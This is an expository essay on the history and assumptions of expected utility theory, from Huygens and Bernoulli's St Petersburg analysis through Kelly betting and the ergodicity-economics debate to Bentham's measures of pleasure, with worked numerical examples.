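# Expected utility maximisation from Bernoulli and Bentham to AI agents: origins, assumptions and limits

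## The rule of maximising expected utility and its terms

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain, as when deciding whether to buy insurance, agree to an operation or carry an umbrella. Its one rule is to list the possible outcomes of each option, give each outcome a number for how good it is (its utility), average each option's numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is, and choose the option with the highest average.

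The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed the rule in 1738. According to Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, economists adopted it only in the 1870s and had mostly abandoned it by the early 1940s, shortly before the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave it a new foundation. It then dominated the economics of risky choice until at least the 1990s. Experiments since the 1970s have provided evidence against it as a description of human behaviour, but no rival has been as widely accepted, and economists still rely on it in finance and in game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Philosophers have used it since the mid-1950s, chiefly as a standard of rational choice. Designers of artificial agents adopted it later.

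### The formula and a worked example

Decision theorists describe an option by its possible outcomes and their probabilities, and they call such a description a lottery, whether or not any tickets change hands. Suppose a lottery *L* leads to outcome *x*₁ with probability *p*₁, to *x*₂ with probability *p*₂, and so on up to *x*ₙ, where exactly one of the outcomes must occur. If *u* is the function that gives each outcome its utility, the expected utility of the lottery is

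$$EU(L) = p_1u(x_1) + p_2u(x_2) + \dots + p_nu(x_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,u(x_i)$$

A sure thing is a lottery with a single outcome of probability 1, so its expected utility is just the utility of that outcome.

A person can choose between 50 euros for certain and a fair coin toss that pays 100 euros on heads and nothing on tails. The expected value of a lottery is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. For the coin toss, this is ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50 euros. If the person's utility for money is the amount of money, so that *u*(*x*) = *x*, then expected utility equals expected value. Both options then have an expected utility of 50, so they are equally good.

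Now suppose the utility of a sum is its square root. The sure 50 euros has a utility of √50, or about 7.07, while the coin toss has an expected utility of ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5, so the sure money is better. The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount that is exactly as good as the lottery. For this toss it is 25 euros, because √25 = 5. A person with this utility function would give up the toss for 30 euros but not for 20.

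Economists define risk aversion as preferring a sure amount to a lottery with the same expected value. In the example, it comes entirely from the shape of the square-root curve. The first 50 euros adds 7.07 to utility and the second 50 only 2.93, so heads would add less utility than tails would take away. Buchak observes in *Decision Theory* that most people would rather have 100 dollars than an even chance of 50 or 150, and that they do not seem irrational for it. The rule does not require a square root or any other particular curve, and people with different curves will have different certainty equivalents.

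Outcomes need not be sums of money either. Moscati gives the example of a raffle with 10,000 tickets at five euros each, in which the winner gets a holiday in Greece and the five euros back. If the holiday has a utility of 60,000 and losing five euros has a utility of −7, buying a ticket has an expected utility of 60,000 × 1/10,000 − 7 × 9,999/10,000, or about −1. Buying a ticket is therefore worse than keeping the money, if keeping it has a utility of 0.

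### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Authors differ on what a utility figure such as 60,000 measures. For Jeremy Bentham and the classical utilitarians it was pleasure or happiness, while most decision theorists today treat it as a summary of a person's preferences. The arithmetic is the same on either reading, but it needs numbers that do more than rank the outcomes.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows that the rule needs more than a ranking of outcomes. A walker who thinks rain 60 per cent likely must decide whether to take an umbrella. Staying dry without one is the best outcome, staying dry with one comes next, and getting wet is worst. If the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2,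 the ranking is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

Ordinal utilities give only the order of the outcomes, so any other numbers in the same order would do just as well. Expected utility needs cardinal utilities, which also give the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes. In the umbrella example, cardinal utilities specify whether the step from getting wet to staying dry with an umbrella is larger or smaller than the step from there to staying dry without carrying one, and by what factor. Ordinal utilities leave that factor open, so averaging them can favour either taking the umbrella or leaving it, depending on which numbers are used.

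The rule needs only a cardinal utility scale, on which differences between utilities can be compared but ratios of utilities mean nothing. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares utility with temperature. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and 20 degrees Celsius is 68, so it means nothing to call the second temperature "twice" the first, because the ratio depends on where the scale puts zero. But the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30 on both scales. We can likewise multiply every utility by the same positive number *a* and then add the same number *b*. Because the probabilities in a lottery add up to 1, the expected utility of every option changes from *EU* to *a* × *EU* + *b*, and the ranking of the options stays the same.

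The choice between 50 euros and the coin toss shows the difference. All four utility functions below rank 0, 50 and 100 euros in the same order.

| Utility of *x* euros | Utility of the sure 50 | Expected utility of the toss | Certainty equivalent of the toss | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √*x* | 7.07 | 5 | 25 euros | the sure 50 |
| 4√*x* + 1 | 29.28 | 21 | 25 euros | the sure 50 |
| *x* | 50 | 50 | 50 euros | neither |
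| *x*² | 2,500 | 5,000 | about 71 euros | the toss |

The utilities in the second row are those in the first, stretched and shifted. Every utility is different, but the choice and the certainty equivalent are the same. The last two rows change the relative gaps between utilities, which changes the choice. Someone with the squared function seeks risk and would turn down a sure 70 euros for the chance of 100.

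Each person's utility scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, so two people's utilities are not on a common scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes two travellers who rank Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff in the same order and agree on which lotteries between Amsterdam and Cardiff are as good as Bangkok. The same utilities can represent both travellers' preferences, although one longs for Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least. This is not a problem as long as the theory deals with one agent at a time.

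### Risk and uncertainty

In the coin and raffle examples the probabilities are given, but in most choices they are not. The economist Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, proposed using "risk" only when the chances can be measured, by calculation or from statistics of past experience, and "uncertainty" when they cannot, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with similar ones. An insurer who covers thousands of houses against fire deals with risk, while a manufacturer who must guess whether anybody will want a new product faces uncertainty.

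Decision theorists now make nearly the same distinction between risk, where the probabilities are given, and uncertainty, where they are not. Someone who buys one ticket in a raffle of 10,000 knows that the chance of winning is 1 in 10,000. A patient considering an operation may have no such figure, but may still be fairly confident that it will succeed and could express that confidence as a probability of 0.9. The patient can then use the formula as before, with the probability now representing a degree of belief.

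People have long disputed whether that is legitimate. Knight's view was closer to the formula than the distinction might suggest. Knight wrote that when a person faces a single case in isolation, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable, because people turn their opinion into a number of successes out of a number of trials and then feel about it as they would about any other probability. An insurer, unlike the manufacturer, can pool many similar cases until the total becomes predictable.

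### Three uses of the rule

People use the rule for different purposes, and much of the argument about it is confused because each side has a different one in mind.

Philosophers call the theory "normative" when it is used as advice about what a sensible person ought to choose. In this use, somebody who buys the bad raffle ticket has made a mistake. Economists and psychologists also use the theory descriptively, to predict or explain what people actually choose. If a buyer agrees that the ticket is a bad buy but buys it anyway, that counts against the theory as a description, but not as advice.

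Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, recount an experiment that shows how far people's choices can depart from expected utility maximisation. More than 1,100 patients, graduate students and physicians imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between two treatments. Under one treatment, 10 patients in 100 die at once, but 38 are still alive after five years. Under the other, nobody dies during treatment, but only 26 live that long. Some participants read these figures as numbers of survivors and others as numbers of deaths. Of those who read about survivors, 37 per cent chose the treatment with no immediate deaths, compared with 61 per cent of those who read about deaths. Both groups had the same outcomes and probabilities, so the wording should have made no difference to anyone maximising expected utility.

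The theory describes those choices badly but does rather well as advice. When the researchers showed people that their answers were inconsistent, most were inclined to change one, though they could not tell which. They seem to have accepted the standard they had failed to meet. Bell and colleagues add that helping real people, who "make mistakes, have remorse, suffer anxieties", takes more than a theory of ideal choice, and they reserve the word "prescriptive" for that practical work.

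The remaining use is specification. An engineer can assign utilities to the outcomes a machine might cause, equip it to estimate probabilities, and program it to take whichever action has the highest expected utility. The formula is then part of the machine's design, rather than a standard it might fall short of or a guess about how it behaves. The lung cancer experiment is no objection to such a design. The engineer's main worry is that the machine will act on any mistakes in the utilities just as it acts on the rest. That worry is no reason for a person who knows what she wants to ignore the rule.

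The uses sometimes support one another. Bell and colleagues describe how economists defend the formula as a rough description of markets by appealing to its merits as advice. These economists argue that if traders strayed too far from it, a few others would profit at their expense, and those who strayed would learn. Buchak describes a further use in philosophy, inferring from a person's choices the beliefs and desires that would make sense of them. Even so, an objection needs to specify which use it targets, because evidence that nobody chooses by the formula may not be evidence that nobody should, or vice versa.

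### Huygens and the expected payoff

Mathematicians calculated expected values before they applied the method to utilities. In 1654 the French mathematicians Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat corresponded about how two gamblers should divide the stakes if they break off a game early. Three years later the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens published the first treatise on the subject. In a letter printed with it, Huygens disclaimed credit for the invention, but added that he had had to work everything out from the beginning because the French had kept their methods hidden.

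Huygens's *Libellus de Ratiociniis in Ludo Aleae* starts from the postulate that a chance of winning something is worth the sum with which a player could obtain the same chance in a fair game. Suppose somebody hides three shillings in one hand and seven in the other and lets you pick a hand. Huygens argued that this offer is worth five shillings. With five shillings, you can find an opponent who also stakes five and agree that the winner will take the ten and give three to the loser. Neither player has an advantage, and you have an even chance of ending with three or seven shillings, as in the original offer. In general, if each player stakes *x* and the winner gives the loser *a*, the winner keeps 2*x* − *a*. For an even chance of *a* or *b*, set 2*x* − *a* equal to *b*, which gives *x* = (*a* + *b*)/2.

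Huygens extended the argument to unequal chances. If there are *p* chances of getting *a* and *q* chances of getting *b*, all equally likely, the gamble is worth (*pa* + *qb*)/(*p* + *q*). For example, three chances of 13 and two of 8 are worth 11. The same method shows how to divide the stakes of the interrupted game. Suppose the stakes go to the first player to win three rounds, and you have won two and your opponent one. Winning the next round would give you everything, and losing it would leave you level, with a claim to half. Your fair share is midway between all and half, which is three quarters of the stakes.

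A modern reader sees expected value in this, with *p*/(*p* + *q*) as the probability of *a*. But Mayo-Wilson notes in *Expectation and Fairness in Huygens' "Value of All Chances"* that Fermat, Pascal and Huygens studied the worth of a gamble first and probability only secondarily.

For half a century most mathematicians in the field considered it settled that a gamble is worth its expected payoff. The idea has some merit, because the winnings from a gamble average out to about that figure over many repetitions. But the argument from fair games shows only that five shillings are at least as good as the gamble, since whoever has five shillings can exchange them for it. To show that the gamble is as good as five shillings, the argument also needs somebody willing to buy it at that price. To a person with square-root utility, the gamble is worth about 4.79 shillings. Buchak gives a starker case,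 in which someone who needs her last dollar for food should not stake it on an even chance of two dollars. And in 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli described a game that has an infinite expected payoff but for which no sensible person would pay very much.

The remedy was to average utilities instead of shillings, which gives the modern rule. Anyone who applies it makes four assumptions. The first is that every outcome has a utility, so someone choosing between the life of an ascetic monk and that of a happy libertine, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, must place both on one scale. The second is that every event that matters has a probability, including events for which Knight thought there was none. The third is that averaging is the right way to combine utilities and probabilities, although a cautious person might care about the worst possible outcome as well as the average.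 The fourth is that the agent can do the calculation, which is easy for a coin toss but much harder for a choice of career, or for a machine whose actions have more possible consequences than anyone could list.

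## Utility as the worth of money in Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli

Nicolaus Bernoulli's game with an infinite expected payoff began as a puzzle about dice. On 9 September 1713 Bernoulli, a mathematician in Basel, sent five problems to Pierre Rémond de Montmort, who had written a French book on games of chance. Richard Pulskamp has translated the letters that followed over nineteen years in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013).

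In the fourth problem, A promises B one coin if B first rolls a six on the first throw of a die, two coins if on the second, three if on the third, and so on. The fifth problem is the same except that the prizes grow faster, for instance by doubling (1, 2, 4, 8, 16). The task in both is to find how much B's position is worth. Montmort replied that neither problem was difficult, since they only required summing a series.

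Nicolaus told Montmort to try it. Let *x* be the worth of B's position in the fourth problem. B has a one-in-six chance of winning a coin on the first roll. Otherwise B starts again with every prize one coin larger, so the position is then worth *x* + 1. Hence *x* = (1 + 5(*x* + 1))/6, which gives six coins. With doubling prizes, a miss doubles the worth of the position, so *x* = (1 + 5 × 2*x*)/6. The solution is minus a quarter of a coin, which is absurd for a game in which B can only win. The algebra works only if *x* is finite, but here it is infinite, because from one roll to the next the prize doubles while the chance of getting it falls by only a sixth. Montmort would not give up the rule of expected payoffs. He promised a full answer, and at the end of 1716 he asked for more time because he was absent-minded and lazy.

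Gabriel Cramer, a young mathematician from Geneva, simplified the game in a letter of May 1728. Somebody tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player receives one ducat if heads comes on the first toss, two if it comes on the second, four on the third, and twice as much for each further toss. The prize doubles each time and its probability halves, so every possible ending adds the same half ducat to the expected payoff:

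$$\tfrac12\times 1+\tfrac14\times 2+\tfrac18\times 4+\dots=\tfrac12+\tfrac12+\tfrac12+\dots=\infty$$

The rule that mathematicians had used since Huygens implied that a player should pay any sum to play the game once. Yet half of all games pay one ducat, and only one in 32 pays more than 16. Cramer thought that no sensible person would pay 20 ducats to play, and none of the correspondents disagreed. Writers now call the game the St Petersburg game, after the academy whose journal printed the most famous solution.

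### Ignoring improbable prizes

Nicolaus's own remedy was to treat very improbable cases as impossible. He told Montmort in 1714 that a player who paid an infinite price would always lose, because it is "morally impossible" that a six would never come up. He concluded that the fair value of a prospect is not always its average.

The phrase came from his uncle Jakob Bernoulli. Neugebauer (2010) explains in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* that Jakob called something morally certain when its probability is so close to complete certainty that nobody could perceive the difference, and morally impossible when its probability is no greater than that difference. Jakob wanted magistrates to set the threshold for moral certainty, perhaps at 99/100 or 999/1000, so that every judge would apply the same one.

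In 1728 Nicolaus tried to calculate the limit for the coin game. If sensible people will not pay 20 ducats, he reasoned, they must regard a prize of more than 20 as impossible. The chance of winning 32 ducats or more is 1/64 + 1/128 + …, or 1/32, so they treat a probability of 1/32 as zero. That removes the 16-ducat prize too, since its probability is also 1/32. The four remaining prizes contribute half a ducat each, so the game is worth two ducats. If they ignore only probabilities smaller than 1/32, it is worth two and a half.

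This calculation is odd because it starts from people's refusal to pay 20 ducats and ends with a price of about two, though the same people might happily pay five. Nicolaus was not satisfied with it either. He admitted that the limits of these small probabilities "are not precise", and he could see no reason to ignore a chance of one in a hundred but not one in ninety-nine. Cramer replied that he could at least ask himself how much money he had any use for, whereas nobody could say at what point a probability becomes zero. Modern philosophers who propose to discount tiny probabilities face the same difficulty.

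### Cramer's two valuations

Cramer kept the probabilities the same but changed how the prizes were valued. He wrote that mathematicians value money by its quantity, while people of good sense value it by the use they can make of it. The expected payoff is infinite only because of the enormous sums a player wins if heads first comes up very late, say on the hundredth toss. Such a sum would give Cramer no more pleasure than ten or twenty million.

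Suppose every prize above 2²⁴ (16,777,216) ducats is worth only as much as 2²⁴ ducats. The first 24 possible endings contribute half a ducat each, or 12 in all. The remaining endings each count as 2²⁴ ducats and have a combined probability of 1/2²⁴, so together they add one ducat, making the game worth 13. The same arithmetic applies if the player values every ducat equally but the opponent has only 2²⁴ ducats to pay out.

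Cramer did not quite believe in the cap, since a hundred million ducats surely give more pleasure than ten million, if not ten times as much. In a postscript he tried letting the pleasure of a sum grow as its square root, so that 40 million ducats please twice as much as 10 million. The expected utility of the game is then

$$\tfrac12\sqrt1+\tfrac14\sqrt2+\tfrac18\sqrt4+\dots=\frac12\left(1+\frac1{\sqrt2}+\frac12+\dots\right)=\frac12\cdot\frac{\sqrt2}{\sqrt2-1}\approx1.71$$

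The sure sum with that utility is 1.71², or about 2.9 ducats. Cramer thought this nearer to common opinion than 13.

Nicolaus was trying to describe how people choose, and he objected to this explanation. He argued that people refuse to pay 20 ducats for the game because they expect to lose the money, not because a hundred million is hardly better than ten million. Cramer replied that he had never claimed to guess what moves most people. He was trying to justify a choice, and wanted a reason that would persuade himself not to pay an infinite price.

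### Bernoulli's logarithm

Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, was then working in St Petersburg. He first attributed the paradox to the small chance of a long game, and later to doubts about whether the other player could pay. In 1731 he sent Nicolaus a draft with a better explanation. The paper appeared in Latin in 1738, and economists know it through Louise Sommer's English translation, *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954).

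Daniel Bernoulli's paper opens with a very poor man who comes by a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal chances. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought the man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. If both judgements are right, the ticket's utility depends on who holds it, even though its price is the same for everyone.

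To get numbers, Daniel assumed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has. By wealth he meant everything that can satisfy a want, including the ability to earn. For example, a beggar who collects ten ducats a year would not agree to stop begging for a payment of fifty. If he demands a hundred, his wealth is a hundred ducats. In this sense, only someone who is starving has no wealth. Daniel knew of exceptions to his assumption, such as a rich prisoner who needs exactly 2,000 ducats more to buy his freedom, but he considered them rare.

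Bernoulli supports the assumption by comparing someone who owns 100,000 ducats with someone who owns 100,000 half-ducats. A ducat, he says, means the same to the richer person as a half-ducat means to the poorer, so a gain of one ducat gives the poorer person twice as much utility. This is plausible, but it doesn't prove the assumption. The example doesn't rule out utility growing as the square root of wealth, in which case halving a fortune would multiply the utility of an extra ducat by only 1.41.

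The rest is calculus. Let *x* be a person's wealth, *a* the wealth at the start, *y* the utility gained since then and *b* any positive constant. Then

$$dy=b\,\frac{dx}{x}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad y=b\ln\frac{x}{a}$$

Utility is the logarithm of wealth. Equal ratios now bring equal utilities: going from 100 ducats to 200 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Suppose a gamble leaves the person with total wealth *w*₁ with probability *p*₁, *w*₂ with probability *p*₂, and so on. The sure wealth *C* that is exactly as good must have the same logarithm as the gamble has on average:

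$$\ln C=p_1\ln w_1+p_2\ln w_2+\dots\qquad\text{and so}\qquad C=w_1^{\,p_1}\,w_2^{\,p_2}\cdots$$

Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the numbers themselves, so *C* is a geometric mean of the possible fortunes, whereas expected value is the arithmetic mean. *C* does not depend on the constant *b*, which cancels out. The geometric mean is lower than the arithmetic mean unless all the fortunes are equal, and a single fortune close to zero reduces it greatly.

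For a player who owns *a* ducats, the St Petersburg game is worth

$$(a+1)^{1/2}(a+2)^{1/4}(a+4)^{1/8}(a+8)^{1/16}\cdots-a$$

The game is then worth exactly two ducats to somebody who owns nothing, and about three to somebody with a fortune of ten, four with a hundred and six with a thousand. Once the fortune is large, doubling it adds only about half a ducat to the game's worth. Daniel remarked that a man would need a tremendous fortune before it made sense to pay 20 ducats to play. By his formula, he would need nearly 300 billion.

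Experiments give some support to Nicolaus's explanation as a description of what people do. Neugebauer asked people what they would pay for versions of the game that stopped after a set number of tosses. Once the game could pay more than 16 euros, allowing more tosses did not change the bids. Somebody with a thousand euros and logarithmic utility would have bid almost half a euro more for each of the next few tosses. Such small differences are hard to detect, but the bidders seem to have ignored the unlikely prizes altogether. The logarithm does not fully fix the rule as advice either, because expected utility is still infinite if the prizes grow fast enough.

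### Bets, insurance and cargo

Daniel also applied his theory to ordinary bets. Suppose two players with 100 ducats each stake 50 on a fair toss. Each will end with 50 or 150, and the geometric mean is √(50 × 150), or about 86.6 ducats, so a fair bet costs each of them more than 13. A player who started with 200 loses only a little over six. Daniel took this as nature's advice to avoid dice, and Bentham later drew the same moral. Daniel also calculated the most a person should stake on an even chance. With a fortune of 100 ducats and a possible gain of 100, the limit is 50, and no gain, however large, justifies staking the whole 100.

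Insurance is a better test, because sensible merchants did buy it at prices above the expected loss. Caius, a merchant in St Petersburg, has goods in Amsterdam that will fetch 10,000 rubles if they arrive. Five ships in a hundred sink on the way, so the expected loss is 500 rubles, but the insurer asks 800. If Caius has *x* rubles besides the goods and insures them, he will have *x* + 9,200 for certain. Otherwise he will have *x* + 10,000 with probability 0.95 and only *x* with probability 0.05. The two options are equally good when

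$$(x+10{,}000)^{19}\,x=(x+9{,}200)^{20}$$

which gives *x* = 5,043. Caius should insure if he has less than that and take the risk if he has more. By the same method, offering the policy is sensible for anyone who owns more than 14,243 rubles. So a poorer merchant and a richer insurer can both gain from a contract in which, counting only money, one party's expected gain is the other's expected loss. At a premium below 500 rubles nobody should sell the policy, however rich.

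Sempronius has 4,000 ducats' worth of goods at home and 8,000 abroad, and one ship in ten sinks. The foreign goods are worth 6,751 ducats to him if they all travel in one ship, and 7,033 if he divides them equally between two. Their expected value is 7,200 in both cases, and their worth to him approaches that figure as he divides them among more ships.

Nicolaus read the draft with pleasure but was not persuaded. He wrote in April 1732 that everyone already knew to spread their risks, since two debtors are less likely to both go bankrupt than one is. He mainly objected that Daniel had not answered his question, which was what one player justly owes another for the advantage that a game gives. A judge setting that price cannot consider how rich the parties are or how much they would enjoy the money. When two players stake equal sums on equal terms, the game is fair, even though both lose by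 it on Daniel's measure.

He was right that the judge and the player face different questions. Huygens had shown how to calculate the fair price a judge needs, and mathematicians had assumed that a player should pay the same amount. But the judge has no good answer for the St Petersburg game, where the fair price is infinite unless someone first decides which chances to ignore. Daniel's rule is for the player, who has to decide whether a given price is worth paying.

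### The long run

Bernoulli averaged the utilities of the possible outcomes instead of the amounts of money. He described the new rule as a "mere paraphrasing" of the old one and gave no argument for taking an average. This leaves open why a person who will get exactly one of the outcomes should care about their average.

The usual answer appeals to the long run. Jakob Bernoulli had proved the theorem now called the law of large numbers, which says that over enough independent repetitions of a bet, the average winnings per bet will almost certainly be as close as you like to the expected value. Someone who accepts every bet with a positive expected value should therefore come out ahead in the end. But people make many of their most important choices only once. The argument also supports choosing bets by their average payoff in money, the rule that the St Petersburg game had discredited. The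 economist Paul Samuelson pointed out that someone who pays a fixed price, however high, for each St Petersburg game is almost certain to be ahead after enough games.

In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson describes offering some colleagues at lunch a bet on a coin toss. They could choose the side, and would win 200 dollars if they were right and lose 100 if they were wrong. One colleague declined because he would feel the loss of 100 dollars more than the gain of 200, but he offered to take a hundred such bets. At first sight this seems sensible, because the hundred bets have an expected gain of 5,000 dollars and lose money only if he calls fewer than 34 tosses correctly, which has a probability of well under one per cent.

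Samuelson proved that somebody who maximises expected utility, and who would refuse a single bet whatever he owned, must also refuse the hundred bets. Suppose 99 tosses are over. The colleague would rather stop than go on to the 100th, because it is a single bet. The 99th toss is then in effect the last, so he would rather stop at 98. The same reasoning applies to each earlier toss, back to the first, which he has already refused. A small chance of losing is not enough to make the hundred bets worth taking, because the possible loss has grown to 10,000 dollars.

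The proof depends on a strong condition, as Samuelson warned. The colleague must refuse the single bet at every level of wealth that the series could bring him to, from 10,000 dollars poorer to 20,000 dollars richer. This requires far more caution than Bernoulli's logarithmic utility implies, since a person with that utility accepts the bet as soon as her fortune exceeds 200 dollars. If the colleague would have accepted the single bet after some early wins, his answer may have been consistent.

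Samuelson argued that the colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of one dollar against two. Repeating a bet adds more risks, while dividing it spreads a single risk over many smaller bets. Sempronius divided his risk by using two ships. An insurance company that insures twice as many ships, by contrast, also doubles its greatest possible loss, and its owners become safer only if there are more of them to share that loss.

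Samuelson also considered a rule that would have suited the colleague, which is to choose whatever is more likely to leave you better off. This rule can rank options in a circle. Suppose bet X is slightly more likely to bring a small gain than a large loss, and bet Z is slightly more likely to bring a small loss than a large gain. By this rule, X is better than doing nothing, and doing nothing is better than Z. But Z is also better than X, because Z turns out better except when X brings its small gain and Z its small loss, which happens only a little more than a quarter of the time.

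### Kelly and bets that compound

Samuelson's colleague would have staked the same sum each time. When a gambler or investor instead stakes a share of everything she owns, her gains and losses compound. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, studied a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable communication line, and found that the maximum growth rate of her capital equals the rate at which the line carries information.

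Take the simplest case, a bet at even odds that she wins with probability *p*. If she stakes a fraction *f* of her capital each time, a win multiplies it by 1 + *f* and a loss by 1 − *f*. Over many bets she wins a share *p* of them, so the logarithm of her capital grows per bet by about

$$p\ln(1+f)+(1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

This is greatest when *f* = 2*p* − 1. With a 60 per cent chance of winning, she should stake a fifth of her capital on each bet, and her capital will then grow by about 2 per cent per bet. Staking everything would give her a higher expected capital, multiplying it by 1.2 with each bet. But she would lose everything unless she won every bet, and the chance of winning ten in a row is about 0.6 per cent. Verkes notes that a gambler who keeps staking everything is certain to lose it all eventually.

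Thorp (1975), in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*, states Kelly's rule as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, which is Bernoulli's rule of 1738. Kelly had derived the logarithm from the way wealth multiplies over repeated bets, without assuming anything about how much pleasure money gives, and he dismissed utility as "too general to shed any light" on his problems.

This strengthens the long-run argument, but only for someone who bets repeatedly with all her capital and cares about how much she eventually has. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) recounts that critics of the Kelly rule accepted the mathematics but objected to imposing the rule on every investor. Someone who needs her savings next year may reasonably want less risk than the rule recommends.

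### Ergodicity economics

The physicist Ole Peters has used Kelly's result to attack expected utility theory. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018) present a repeated gamble in which heads adds 50 per cent to the player's wealth and tails removes 40 per cent. A player who starts with 100 euros has either 150 or 60 after the first toss, an average of 105, and the average keeps growing by 5 per cent per round. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5 per cent per round. After a hundred rounds the average is about 13,000 euros, but a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has about 50 cents, and only about one player in seven has made a profit.

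Peters and Adamou use the physicists' term "ergodic" for a quantity whose average over many parallel copies equals its average over a long time in a single copy. Wealth in this gamble is not ergodic. Peters holds that the average over copies is irrelevant to a person who lives through only one of them, and in *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) he put the burden of proof on anyone who uses it. He and Adamou recommend choosing the option that makes wealth grow fastest over time, because in the long run it is almost certain to leave a person richer than any other option. This rule resembles the one Samuelson rejected, but each option now has a single growth rate, so preferences cannot be circular.

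Maximising the expected logarithm of wealth gives the fastest growth if gains and losses multiply, while maximising expected wealth does so if they add up. Other patterns of growth correspond to other utility curves, including Cramer's square root. Peters and Adamou conclude that a utility curve reflects a person's circumstances more than her temperament, and that when the curve does not match those circumstances, "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility".

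Their gamble is a weaker objection than this suggests. Bernoulli would have turned it down, since √(150 × 60) is about 95 euros, less than the 100 the player starts with. A player who accepts it again and again values every euro equally, however many she has. She gets what she wants, a small chance of a vast fortune, and anyone who finds her foolish probably does not value money as she does. A player with logarithmic utility who could choose her stake would bet a quarter of her wealth each time, and her wealth would grow by about 0.6 per cent per round in the long run.

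The warning is more useful to a designer who has to choose what a machine should maximise. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026), a program trained by trial and error to raise its expected return chose what fraction of its wealth to stake on a gamble of this kind. It learned to do better than it would have by staking everything, but still ended with less than it started with.

In *The trouble with Bernoulli 1738*, Peters also accuses Bernoulli of a plain mistake in calculating the highest price worth paying for a lottery ticket. The price should be subtracted from the player's wealth whatever the ticket wins. Bernoulli's general recipe instead equates the expected utility gained from the prizes, as if the ticket were free, with the utility lost by paying for it and winning nothing. By that recipe, somebody with ten ducats should pay no more than 0.91 ducats for a certain prize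 of one ducat, which is absurd.

The charge is correct. Bernoulli's method works for an even bet in which the player either wins a sum or loses the stake, but he was wrong to extend it to tickets in general. The mistake does not affect his treatment of the St Petersburg game, where he did subtract the price, or his calculations for Caius and Sempronius, which compare final fortunes.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply to the larger claim with a counterexample. A person has 10,000 dollars and faces three rounds. Under process A, each round is certain to divide her wealth by a thousand, so she ends with a tiny fraction of a cent. Under process B, each round multiplies her wealth by ten, except for a chance of one in 10,000 that it divides it by 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Her chance of ending with ten million dollars under B is above 0.999. Yet A has the higher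 average growth rate, because the expected logarithm of her wealth (to base ten) falls by 3 per round under A and by about 19 under B. Peters could answer that three rounds are not a long run, but people also have to make short-term choices. The example counts equally against treating Bernoulli's logarithm as right for everyone.

The evidence from behaviour is also in dispute. Peters and Adamou predict that people will become more cautious when gains and losses multiply instead of adding up, and they cite experiments in which people did. In one, participants started with about 150 dollars and made 312 choices between gambles under each condition. The experimenters then paid them according to ten of those rounds, drawn at random. Doctor and colleagues, who discuss a preliminary version of the study, object that the analysis treated every round as if it paid out by itself. They add that multiplied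 gambles are harder to assess, which could make people cautious whatever their utility.

Doctor and colleagues mainly reply that expected utility theory never assumed ergodicity. The theory ranks the options open to one person, who may be choosing only once, and the ranking makes sense even if nobody receives the average. Any decision under risk involves imagining outcomes that will not happen, which requires no parallel universes. This answers Peters's objection but doesn't explain why a person should use the average. For that, Doctor and colleagues point to Frank Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Leonard Savage, who in the twentieth century derived the average from conditions on a single person's preferences, without relying on a long run.

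## Utility as pleasure in Bentham, and its decline in economics

Most people who wrote about utility meant pleasure for some 150 years before anyone derived expected utility from conditions on preferences. The English jurist Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) did most to establish that meaning. He wanted codes of law that would produce as much happiness as possible, so he needed a way to tell which of two laws would produce more. He set out his method in chapter IV of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, which was printed in 1780 and published in 1789.

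Bernoulli had considered what a gamble is worth to the person who takes it. Half a century later, Bentham measured the worth of an act or a law by the pleasure and pain it brings to a whole community. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015), he held that pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil.

### The seven circumstances

In Bentham's account, a pleasure or pain matters more to a person if it is more intense, lasts longer, is more certain or comes sooner. Besides these four circumstances, he considered "fecundity", the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow, and "purity", the chance that feelings of the opposite kind will not. A night's drinking is an impure pleasure if a headache is likely in the morning. The last circumstance is "extent", the number of people affected.

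Intensity and duration together give the size of a feeling. Certainty is the probability of the feeling itself, while fecundity and purity are probabilities about what may follow it. Bentham conceded that these last two strictly belong to the act, not the feeling. Nearness weights a feeling by how soon it comes, and Bernoulli's rule has no such weight. Extent is the number of people whose sums must be added together.

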